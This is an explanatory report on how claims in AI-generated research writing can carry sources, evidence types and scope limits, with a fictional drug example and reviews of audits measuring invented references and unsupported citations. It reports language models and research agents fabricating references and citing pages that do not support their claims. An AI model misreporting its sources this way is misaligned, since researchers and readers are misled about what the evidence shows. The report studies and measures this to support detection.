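# Sources, Evidence Types and Scope Limits for Claims in AI-Generated Research Writing

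## What it means to give a claim a source, a type of evidence and a limit

Scholarly writers are expected to show where a statement comes from if readers might doubt it, usually with a citation, so that readers can look up the source and judge for themselves. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write research reports, literature reviews and whole papers that appear to follow this convention. They write them faster than people can check them, and a citation that looks right may point to a source that doesn't exist, or to a study that found something narrower than the claim it is cited for.

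One proposed remedy is to give every claim a source, an evidence type and scope limits. A claim here is a single statement that a person can check against evidence on its own. The source must be one that readers can open. The evidence type is the kind of support the claim has: a randomised trial, an observational study, a computation, a secondary report or the writer's own inference. The scope limits state where the claim holds, such as for a particular population, dose, period, dataset or model version.

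### From a sentence to a record

Researchers test an imaginary drug, ombradine, on 200 adults aged 40 to 60 with mildly high blood pressure, excluding people with kidney disease. They randomly assign participants to take either 10 mg of ombradine a day or a placebo. After twelve weeks, the average systolic pressure (the upper figure in a blood pressure reading) is 6 mmHg lower in the ombradine group than in the placebo group.

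A summary of this trial might contain the sentence "Ombradine lowers blood pressure." A reader can't tell who took the drug, for how long, or what evidence supports the claim. A claim record stores the same finding with its source, evidence type and scope limits in separate fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In adults aged 40 to 60 with mildly high blood pressure, 10 mg of ombradine a day lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo over twelve weeks. |
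| Source | The trial report: authors, title, journal, year, permanent identifier |
| Source passage | The sentence in the results that gives the 6 mmHg difference between the groups |
| Evidence type | Randomised trial, 200 participants |
| Scope limits | Ages 40 to 60; mildly high blood pressure; no kidney disease; 10 mg a day; twelve weeks; comparison with placebo |

Most of the limits appear both in the sentence and in their own field, because writers often shorten sentences. If an editor or a language model later cuts the claim down to "ombradine lowers blood pressure", the field still holds the age range and the twelve weeks, so anyone can check the shortened claim against it. The source and passage fields record the claim's provenance, the traceable path from a claim back to the passage, data or computation it rests on. For a figure that a program calculated, the path would lead to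 the code and the dataset.

Recent papers describe records of this kind. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) gives every substantive claim a permanent identifier, a claim type, an evidence basis, a level of uncertainty and a "validation route" (whatever could check or refute the claim). The evidence field can contain an explicit statement that there is no evidence, which is sensible because an empty field could also mean that someone forgot to fill it in. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a writing system for the applied sciences with a "minimal evidence record" that links claims in a manuscript to citations, user inputs, computations, figures, tables and logs. The entries in a claim record are themselves claims and can be wrong. In *Paper Pilot*, language models propose the claims and their types, and the paper gives no figures for how accurately they do so.

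### When a source supports a claim

A source supports a claim when a reader of the source would agree that the claim matches what is written there. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives the modern form of this definition and calls the standard "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the part of a document that a system offers as the source for *s*, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

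The test works only on a statement that people can understand by itself once they know the date. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, because nobody knows who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" does not qualify either, because it does not say when he was 25. Adding that he was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" was released makes the statement testable. Most sentences in a conversation depend on earlier ones, so Rashkin and colleagues first rewrite the sentence as a self-contained paraphrase and then apply the test to the paraphrase.

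A source can support a statement without using the same words. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the statement about his age, although the reader has to subtract. How much reasoning a reader may add is a matter of judgement. Rashkin and colleagues had five people rate each example and took the majority view. Raters first saw the statement without its source and answered whether they understood it. They then saw the source and answered whether it supported all of the information in the statement. The order matters because a rater who has already seen the source tends to use it to fill the gaps in a vague statement.

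### Four questions about one citation

When the ombradine claim has a reference, a reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the model used it, and whether the claim keeps the source's limits. Small changes to the example can make each of these conditions fail while the others mostly hold.

Suppose the model reads the real trial report, copies the right passage and writes an accurate claim, but prints a reference whose title and journal match no publication. The claim has a sound source, but the reference doesn't lead to it. If the model invents the whole study, the other questions don't apply. Software can catch a nonexistent reference by looking it up in a database, but the lookup can't catch any other kind of error. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats whether a reference exists and whether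 it supports the claim as "orthogonal", so a good result on one gives no information about the other.

Now suppose the reference is correct but the report contains different results. Over the trial, pressure fell by 6 mmHg in the ombradine group and by 5 mmHg in the placebo group. The model has read the report but mistaken the fall within one group for the difference between the two. The source is real, and the age range, dose and duration in the model's sentence are accurate, but the source does not support the claim.

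A failure of use is harder to see. The model may have learned the ombradine result from a news article in its training data, written the sentence from that, and then searched for a paper to cite. If it finds the trial report, the text is identical to what a careful author would have written from the report. But the text lacks citation faithfulness, the property that the cited source influenced what the model wrote. The terminology is unsettled. Both the 2026 paper on agentic synthesis and *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI systems that search the web, use "citation faithfulness" for what this report calls support.

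The last variant is the loose sentence, "Ombradine lowers blood pressure", with a correct reference to a report the model did read. Many readers would accept it as supported, since the drug, the outcome and the direction of the effect all match. It fails under the instructions Rashkin and colleagues gave their raters, because a statement that leaves out important context counts as "not fully attributable". A strict test of support therefore already includes the limits. Checking them separately is still useful, because a yes or no does not record what went wrong, and a sentence that drops the age range needs a different correction from one that misreads the result. A lenient judge may also miss the omission.

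### Support is not truth

The four questions do not cover whether ombradine works. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of their definition and proposed that other measures deal with both. If the trial's laboratory mislabelled its samples, the claim may be false even though the claim record above is flawless.

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the condition "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some scientists also cited the preprints.

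The team had made the hoax easy to spot. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the authors belonged to a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". At least one of the preprints contained a statement that the whole paper was made up. This complicates the case as an example of support without truth, because whether a source supports a claim can depend on how much of the source the checker reads. A checker who saw only a paragraph of symptoms would probably agree that the preprint reports a real disease, but anyone who read it to the end would not.

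The opposite mismatch is more common. Suppose ombradine does lower blood pressure, but the model cites a paper about the drug's effect on sleep. The claim is true, but the cited paper doesn't support it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), a study of automatic attribution measures, makes the general point that an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. A test that grades only correctness will miss this, and so will a reader who already knows the answer.

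Judging the source is a separate task. As *Verified Misguidance* points out, rating schemes usually treat quality as a fixed property of a page, although the same page can suit one question but not another. The ombradine trial, for example, is a good source on blood pressure after twelve weeks but a poor one on the drug's long-term safety.

### Where the limits sit in an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out the idea that a claim comes with parts of different kinds in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He thought the logician's division into premises and conclusion was too coarse for most real reasoning. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the model using Toulmin's example of whether a man named Harry is a British subject. The table shows this example beside the ombradine claim.

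| Part | Role | Harry | Ombradine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion that needs defending | Harry is a British subject. | Ombradine lowers systolic pressure. |
| Data | What the claim rests on | Harry was born in Bermuda. | Pressure was 6 mmHg lower in the ombradine group. |
| Warrant | The rule that leads from data to claim | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. | If chance formed the groups, a clear difference between them generally comes from the drug. |
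| Backing | The reason to accept the rule | Statutes on nationality | Statistical theory and long experience with randomised trials |
| Qualifier | How strongly or how widely the claim holds | Presumably | Probably, at 10 mg a day for twelve weeks, in adults aged 40 to 60 |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances that set the rule aside | His parents were aliens, or he became an American. | The patient has kidney disease. |

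ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, a page from a French research laboratory, presents Toulmin's model as a dialogue. A challenger asks for the data, then the warrant, then the backing, and finally objects that special facts may make this case an exception. The person making the claim concedes only then that it holds presumably, not necessarily. A careful author makes this kind of concession before anyone objects, by stating the claim's scope limits.

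Limits fall into the qualifier and the rebuttal, but versions of Toulmin's model divide them differently. In Toulmin's account, as Verheij reports it, the qualifier expresses the strength of the step from data to claim, with words such as "presumably". *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for people and language models to edit an argument together, widens the qualifier to cover "strength or scope". In its example, which argues that a city should add protected bike lanes, the qualifier is "especially on busy urban corridors" and the rebuttal excludes places where losing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access. On this wider reading, the age range of the ombradine trial is a qualifier. On Toulmin's narrower reading, it would have to appear as an exception or as part of the claim.

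The model also explains why a record needs an evidence type. Toulmin noticed that similar-looking warrants can rest on different kinds of backing. A whale is a mammal by a system of classification, a Bermudan was British by statute, and a statement about the religion of most Saudis rests on statistics. In medicine, the study design provides the backing. Suppose doctors had chosen which patients took ombradine, and the same 6 mmHg gap appeared. The warrant about chance would no longer apply, because the doctors might have given the drug to healthier people. A reader who sees "observational study" in the evidence field knows that the number supports a weaker claim.

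Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, applies similar thinking to research done with AI. Li writes a scientific claim as Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*), where *h* is the hypothesis, *s* the strength of the assertion, *b* its boundary and *m* its modal status. Claims within a field can then be ranked by strength, and evidence licenses only some of them. Li calls the move from a licensed claim to a stronger, unlicensed one "claim drift". The trial licenses a statement about twelve weeks of ombradine in middle-aged adults; "ombradine lowers blood pressure" is a stronger claim, and "ombradine prevents strokes" is stronger still. When the evidence falls short, an author can collect more of it, weaken the claim, narrow its boundary or change its modal status. Li also asks authors to state a "non-claim" beside each claim, which is the tempting stronger version that the evidence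 does not license. For ombradine this might read "not shown to prevent strokes". Non-claims are useful alongside a list of limits because they identify the particular mistake that readers are likely to make. Li's paper is a conceptual framework and does not test whether the practice reduces errors.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

In generation-time citation, an AI model writes the text and the reference marks together, in one pass. In post-hoc citation, it writes a draft first, and a separate step adds or checks references. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), which presents a generation-time method, a single pass is efficient but relies on the model to follow the citation format. That paper uses "post-hoc" more narrowly, for methods that trace a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model. These methods give finer detail and work on models without special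 training, but they need more computation.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets. Two expert raters judged 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset, and found every claim properly backed in 78% of the post-hoc outputs and 69% of the generation-time outputs. Citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection appeared in 37% of the post-hoc outputs and 41% of the generation-time outputs. Nearly all the methods ran on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so these rates do not describe the best current systems.

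Some of the automatic scores are hard to interpret. On a fact-checking dataset called FEVER, generation-time citation scored 94% for correctness and 27% for coverage. Correctness is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, yet the paper defines coverage in almost the same words as recall. The effect of retrieval, which lets the model search a collection of documents, is clearer. Retrieval raised the correctness of generation-time citation on FEVER from 27% to 77%. This increase is far larger than the gap between the two approaches in the human ratings, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that citation quality depends mainly on retrieval.

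Whether the model used a source depends partly on when the system found it. A paper found after the draft is complete cannot have shaped the text, however well it fits, unless the system then revises the text to reflect it. If the model cites retrieved documents as it writes, the source was at least part of its input, but the model may still have written from memory without using it.

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence, which they gathered in February 2025. They sort systems by the moment at which the evidence arrives. In 73 papers the system searches first and writes from what it finds. In 25 the user supplies the documents, in 22 the system writes first and searches afterwards, and in five the model decides during writing when to search. (A paper can count in more than one group.)

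The survey also records how much of the source each citation points to. In 43% of the papers, citations point to whole documents, and in 40% they point to paragraphs. Only 12% cite single sentences, and 2% cite individual words or word fragments. Citations are placed more precisely in the generated text. In 62% of the papers they appear in-line, directly after a statement, so readers can check one claim at a time. This works as long as the sentence makes only one claim. In "ombradine lowers blood pressure and improves sleep", a single citation at the end does not show which half the source supports.

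The survey's categories do not include evidence type or scope limits. Schreieder and colleagues classify cited evidence by its format (text, graph, table or image), not by whether it comes from a trial or an opinion piece. They group 300 evaluation metrics under seven headings, from attribution and correctness to linguistic quality, but none covers whether a claim keeps the limits of its source. The most common kind of system would cite the ombradine report as a whole, leaving the reader to find the results sentence, the age range and the exclusion of people with kidney disease.

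## References that do not exist in published papers

Software can check whether a cited source exists more easily than it can answer the other three questions about a citation. Several research groups have used database lookups to count invented references in published work. They usually call these references "hallucinated", the term for plausible but false output from a language model.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections, arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), and from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. The team randomly sampled 10% of PubMed Central's recent papers.

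### From an unmatched title to an invented one

The audit checks only titles. A program extracts the title from each reference and searches for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work. Close wording counts as a match, so a misspelled title does not count as nonexistent. This step matched 95.1% of references. Many of the rest pointed to non-academic sources or had badly extracted titles. A language model removed the non-academic items and corrected the titles, and a second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or several papers citing the same title.

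That last rule is lenient, since an invented title can pass once enough authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear there only because papers cite them. As these entries accumulate, this kind of check will miss more invented references.

Some of the references that remain unmatched are real works, such as items that no major database lists. The unmatched share was roughly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the rate of ordinary errors and count only the excess as hallucinated. If 150 of every 10,000 references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 190 do now, the method estimates that 40 are invented, but it can't identify which 40. It also assumes that ordinary errors have not become more common.

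| Collection | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number invented that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The percentages are shares of references, not of papers. The August numbers add up to a total of about 12,700, nearly two-thirds of which comes from PubMed Central. The PubMed Central figure of 8,140 must be scaled up from the 10% sample, because it is 0.27% of about 3 million references, roughly ten times what the sample contains for an average month. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 for 2025 by assuming that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. They call this estimate conservative because their matching allows for spelling and formatting errors and the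 four collections cover only part of the scientific literature.

### Who cites them, and who catches them

Invented references are spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth) rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with half or more rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors ask a model for references, get a mix of real and invented ones, and use some without checking them.

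Rates of invented references are highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among small teams and less experienced authors. The last author of an affected arXiv paper had 62% fewer earlier publications than the last author of a comparable paper, and in PubMed Central the gap was 27%. Across the subfields of arXiv, the estimated use of AI in writing correlates moderately with the rate of invented references (r = 0.44). This supports the view that language models drive the increase, but it doesn't show that a model produced any particular reference.

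Reviewers miss these references partly because they look right. Many of the author names match no real person, but those that match a real researcher belong to people with, on average, 69% more publications than researchers cited in comparable real references. A reviewer who recognises a prominent name in the right field has little reason to check the reference.

Manuscripts rejected by arXiv moderators contain invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references still pass moderation, which was never meant to audit reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had lower rates of invented references and the least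 influential tenth had higher rates, with no clear trend in between.

### The same problem counted in other units

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began a separate audit after an AI chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary he was polishing. He had checked the references himself but missed that one, and a journal editor caught it, as he recounts in an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz and colleagues screened about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026.

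CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how researchers used software to check references by their identifiers. The software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. If the two disagreed, and the mismatch survived several filters, the software searched four databases for the cited work. A work found under another identifier counted as a reference error, while one found in none of the databases counted as fabricated. The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

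Accounts of this audit mix two rates. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, or about 36 per 10,000. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 to 56.9 over the same period. The second rate is higher because some papers contain several fabricated references. The widely reported "12-fold" increase refers to the second rate and runs only to the end of 2025, when it was 51.3.

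The audit's rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 for other papers almost certainly count papers containing fabricated references, although 林 reports them as counts of the references themselves. Over the whole period, the audit found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. If the two rates counted references, nearly every paper would have to be a review to produce that average. The audit also found 11.4 affected papers per 10,000, which is consistent with the two rates if most papers were not reviews.

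Neither rate can be compared directly with the percentages from Zhao and colleagues, which are shares of references. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper on average, so 51.3 per 10,000 papers is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. One likely reason is that the Lancet audit examined only references with a PubMed identifier and, as HealthDay (2026) reports, excluded the other 23%. The audit could therefore detect an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The team also estimated that 91% of its detections were correct but, as Practical Neurology notes, did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. The Lancet figure is best treated as a minimum, though it has the advantage of resting on specific references that anyone can look up.

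The Lancet audit doesn't establish who or what invented the references. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes alongside AI. They note that the sharp rise in mid-2024 fits the widespread adoption of language models in 2023 plus the usual publication delay. That delay can't explain why preprints, which appear soon after submission, show their steepest rise at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that researchers began using AI tools to find references later than they began using them to polish prose.

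At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

Checking by hand gives firmer results on a smaller scale. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) used software to flag suspicious references in more than 17,000 papers from computational linguistics conferences, and people then verified each flagged reference. According to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, the number of these papers with invented references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. The direction of change is the same despite the different field and method.

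### Dead links and invented links

AI systems that search the web cite pages as well as papers, and a cited address that doesn't work may be invented or may belong to a real page that has since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguish the two using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages. They first request each address and count it as broken if the connection fails or the server returns an error, other than the one sites use to block automated visitors. They then classify a broken address as "stale" if the archive has a copy, which shows that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it has none.

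The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it counts as invented. This error raises the rates, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds.

The test covered about 23,000 addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search many sources over many steps and write long reports. The other eight were language models with web search. The table gives results for six of the systems as percentages of all the addresses each one cited.

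| System | Addresses | Broken | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

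Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, and the eight search models invented 4.8%. Rao and colleagues conclude that agents invent more, but the agents' pooled figure mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the search models did on average. Stale links can be a mildly good sign, since they suggest that a system took the address from an out-of-date search index. Four OpenAI search models had no stale links, as one would expect if they composed addresses without copying them from search results. All ten systems date from 2024 and 2025, so current systems may have different rates.

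A second test used 168,021 web addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited in answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. The share of broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include links that once worked, so part of the difference between fields may come from how often their websites change.

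Rao and colleagues also built a small tool, urlhealth, that runs the same kind of check while a model is answering. The model submits its addresses, and the tool reports which ones fail so that the model can replace them. On 435 questions, the reported share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's breakdown of the final answers doesn't quite match these figures. For GPT-5.1, it lists 0.6% stale and 1.8% invented addresses, or 2.4% in all. That would make the reduction about sevenfold, not the reported 26-fold.

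The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. When the team opened a sample of such addresses from the earlier test in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share held here, about 2% of the addresses from Claude and GPT-5.1 would be dead links that the tool had missed. A model also has to act on the results, and the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

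### What a lookup can settle

Software can look up references with little effort before a paper reaches a reviewer, but dealing with false alarms takes more work. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on 104 hand-verified references, 33 of which had problems. The best tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. The most conservative tool flagged 20 sound references and caught only 18 of the bad ones. The test covered just three documents, so these rates are rough. If 27 in every 10,000 references are invented, as in PubMed Central, even the most conservative tool would flag about 2,800 real references in every 10,000. Someone would have to check each of those, or the software would need further filters like those in the Lancet audit.

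A reference that passes may still be attached to a claim its source doesn't make. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common and harder to detect than nonexistent references. Both problems appeared in a report from outside science, on AI in customer service. The consulting firm KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed what it said about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero, which makes a citation checker, judged in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, and that only one of those five fully supported its claim.

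## Whether cited pages support what AI research reports say

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim requires reading the page and comparing it with the claim. A single AI research report can contain more than a hundred cited statements, so most large audits use a language model as an automated judge. The results range from under 40% support to over 90%, and much of the variation comes from differences in counting methods. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

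### Recall and precision

The 51.5% is citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and the 74.5% is citation precision, the share of citations that help support their statement. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned both into rules that software can apply. Suppose a statement *s* has a set of citations *C*, and a checking model φ returns 1 if a text supports a statement and 0 if it doesn't.

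- The recall of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the sources in *C* joined into one text. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it doesn't support the statement alone, and the other citations do so without it.
- The precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

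An answer's citation recall is the average over its statements, and its citation precision is the average over its citations. The table applies these rules to a five-sentence answer about ombradine, the imaginary blood pressure drug. Source A is the trial report, B is a regulator's approval notice, and C is a general article about high blood pressure.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Citations that count |
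|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ombradine lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo. | A | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2. The trial had 200 participants, and the regulator approved the drug a year later. | A, B | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 3. Participants took 10 mg a day. | A, C | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 4. The drug also improves sleep. | C | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 5. Serious side effects were rare. | none | 0 | none to count |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. In sentence 2, A gives the number of participants and B gives the approval. Both citations count because the sentence needs both. In sentence 3, A gives the dose and C adds nothing. Sentence 5 fails because it has no citation, even though the trial report would support it.

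The rules can give a citation no credit for partial support. If sentence 4 read "The drug lowers blood pressure and improves sleep" and cited A, then A would support half the sentence but still score 0 for precision. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Some studies instead report the share of whole answers that are fully supported. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presents SourceCheckup, a system that has a model answer a medical question in two or three sentences with web addresses, then splits the answer into separate medical facts. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises the findings: between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support, and even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. The same system can score much lower on whole answers than on individual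 statements. If 70% of statements are supported and each answer contains four statements, only about 24% of answers (0.7⁴) would be fully supported, assuming that errors are independent.

### A grid of citations and a grid of support

Recall and precision cover only the sources that a statement cites. An audit can also check whether another source on the list supports the statement. *DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, did this for public AI search engines and deep research agents. It used 303 questions, 168 from a website about controversial issues and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results describe the systems as they were on 27 August 2025.

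A language model splits each answer into statements and marks those that help to answer the question. Software downloads the text of every listed source, except the roughly 15% that it can't open. It then builds a citation matrix, a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell is marked if the statement cites the source. An automated judge compares every statement with every source, cited or not, and marks a second grid, the factual support matrix, wherever the source supports the statement. The audit needed about 80,000 comparisons. Here are the two grids for the ombradine answer, laid over each other.

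| Sentence | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cited, supports | supports | |
| 2 | cited | cited | |
| 3 | cited, supports | | cited |
| 4 | | | cited |
| 5 | supports | | |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement, here 2 out of 6, or 33%. Citation thoroughness is the share of cells marked "supports" that are also cited, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. A statement is unsupported if no source in its row supports it, as with sentences 2 and 4.

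Sentence 2 passed the recall test but fails here because the judge sees only one source at a time. That result assumes partial support counts as no support. The judge can answer "partial", but the paper doesn't explain how those answers are recorded in its yes-or-no grid. Sentence 5 failed the recall test because it had no citation, but it counts as supported here because the trial report is on the list.

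The full audit has eight measures. The table gives results for three deep research agents, in percent.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers without points on both sides | 54.7 | 80.1 | 63.1 |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in the most confident language | 15.2 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 87.5 | 12.4 | 22.5 |
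| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0.0 | 14.5 | 57.5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5 | 53.6 | 97.5 |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to cover the supported statements | 87.5 | 33.1 | 5.5 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1 | 50.3 | 58.0 |
| Citation thoroughness | Possible accurate citations that the answer includes | 87.5 | 27.1 | 9.1 |

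Citation accuracy ranged from 39% to 79% across the deep research configurations (rounded to 40–80% in the paper). Ordinary web search with GPT-5 scored 31%. The one-sidedness figures are partly due to one-sided questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is hard to reconcile with the rest of its column. Its average answer had about 30 statements, 8 sources and 6 citations. If 58% of the citations are accurate, each answer has three or four accurate citations. If those are 9.1% of all the possible ones, the support grid must have about 38 marks. Each statement can have at most 8 marks, one per source, so the marks must cover at least five statements. But if 97.5% of the 30 statements are unsupported, less than one is supported. Averages over many answers don't combine exactly, but a gap this large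 suggests an error somewhere.

GPT-5's good result is also doubtful. Its shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, as do those of two other configurations in the table of deep research results, though nothing in the definitions requires this. The 12.5% listed as unsupported may be the share of irrelevant statements, entered by mistake.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

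In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited 14 more recent models. All six authors work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, and the paper recommends building checks like theirs into research agents. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software split the reports into sentences, paired the sentences with their citations and ran three tests on each pair: whether the link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A language model judged topic and support. The table shows the percentage of pairs that passed each test for eight of the models.

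| Model | Link opens | Same topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |

Links opened more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, a higher rate than for most of the older systems that Rao and colleagues tested. The cited pages supported the reports' claims much less often, at 39% to 77% for the 11 leading commercial models. A reader who clicks on a few citations and sees pages on the right subject could easily conclude that the report is well sourced.

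Onweller and colleagues argue that models that give more citations are less accurate, and point to the contrast between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. That contrast comes mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other three Claude models scored between 52% and 59%, within OpenAI's range of 39% to 59%.

In a separate experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how much GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could search by limiting them to between 2 and 150 tool calls. A tool call is one use of a tool such as web search. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the page supported the claim.

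| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

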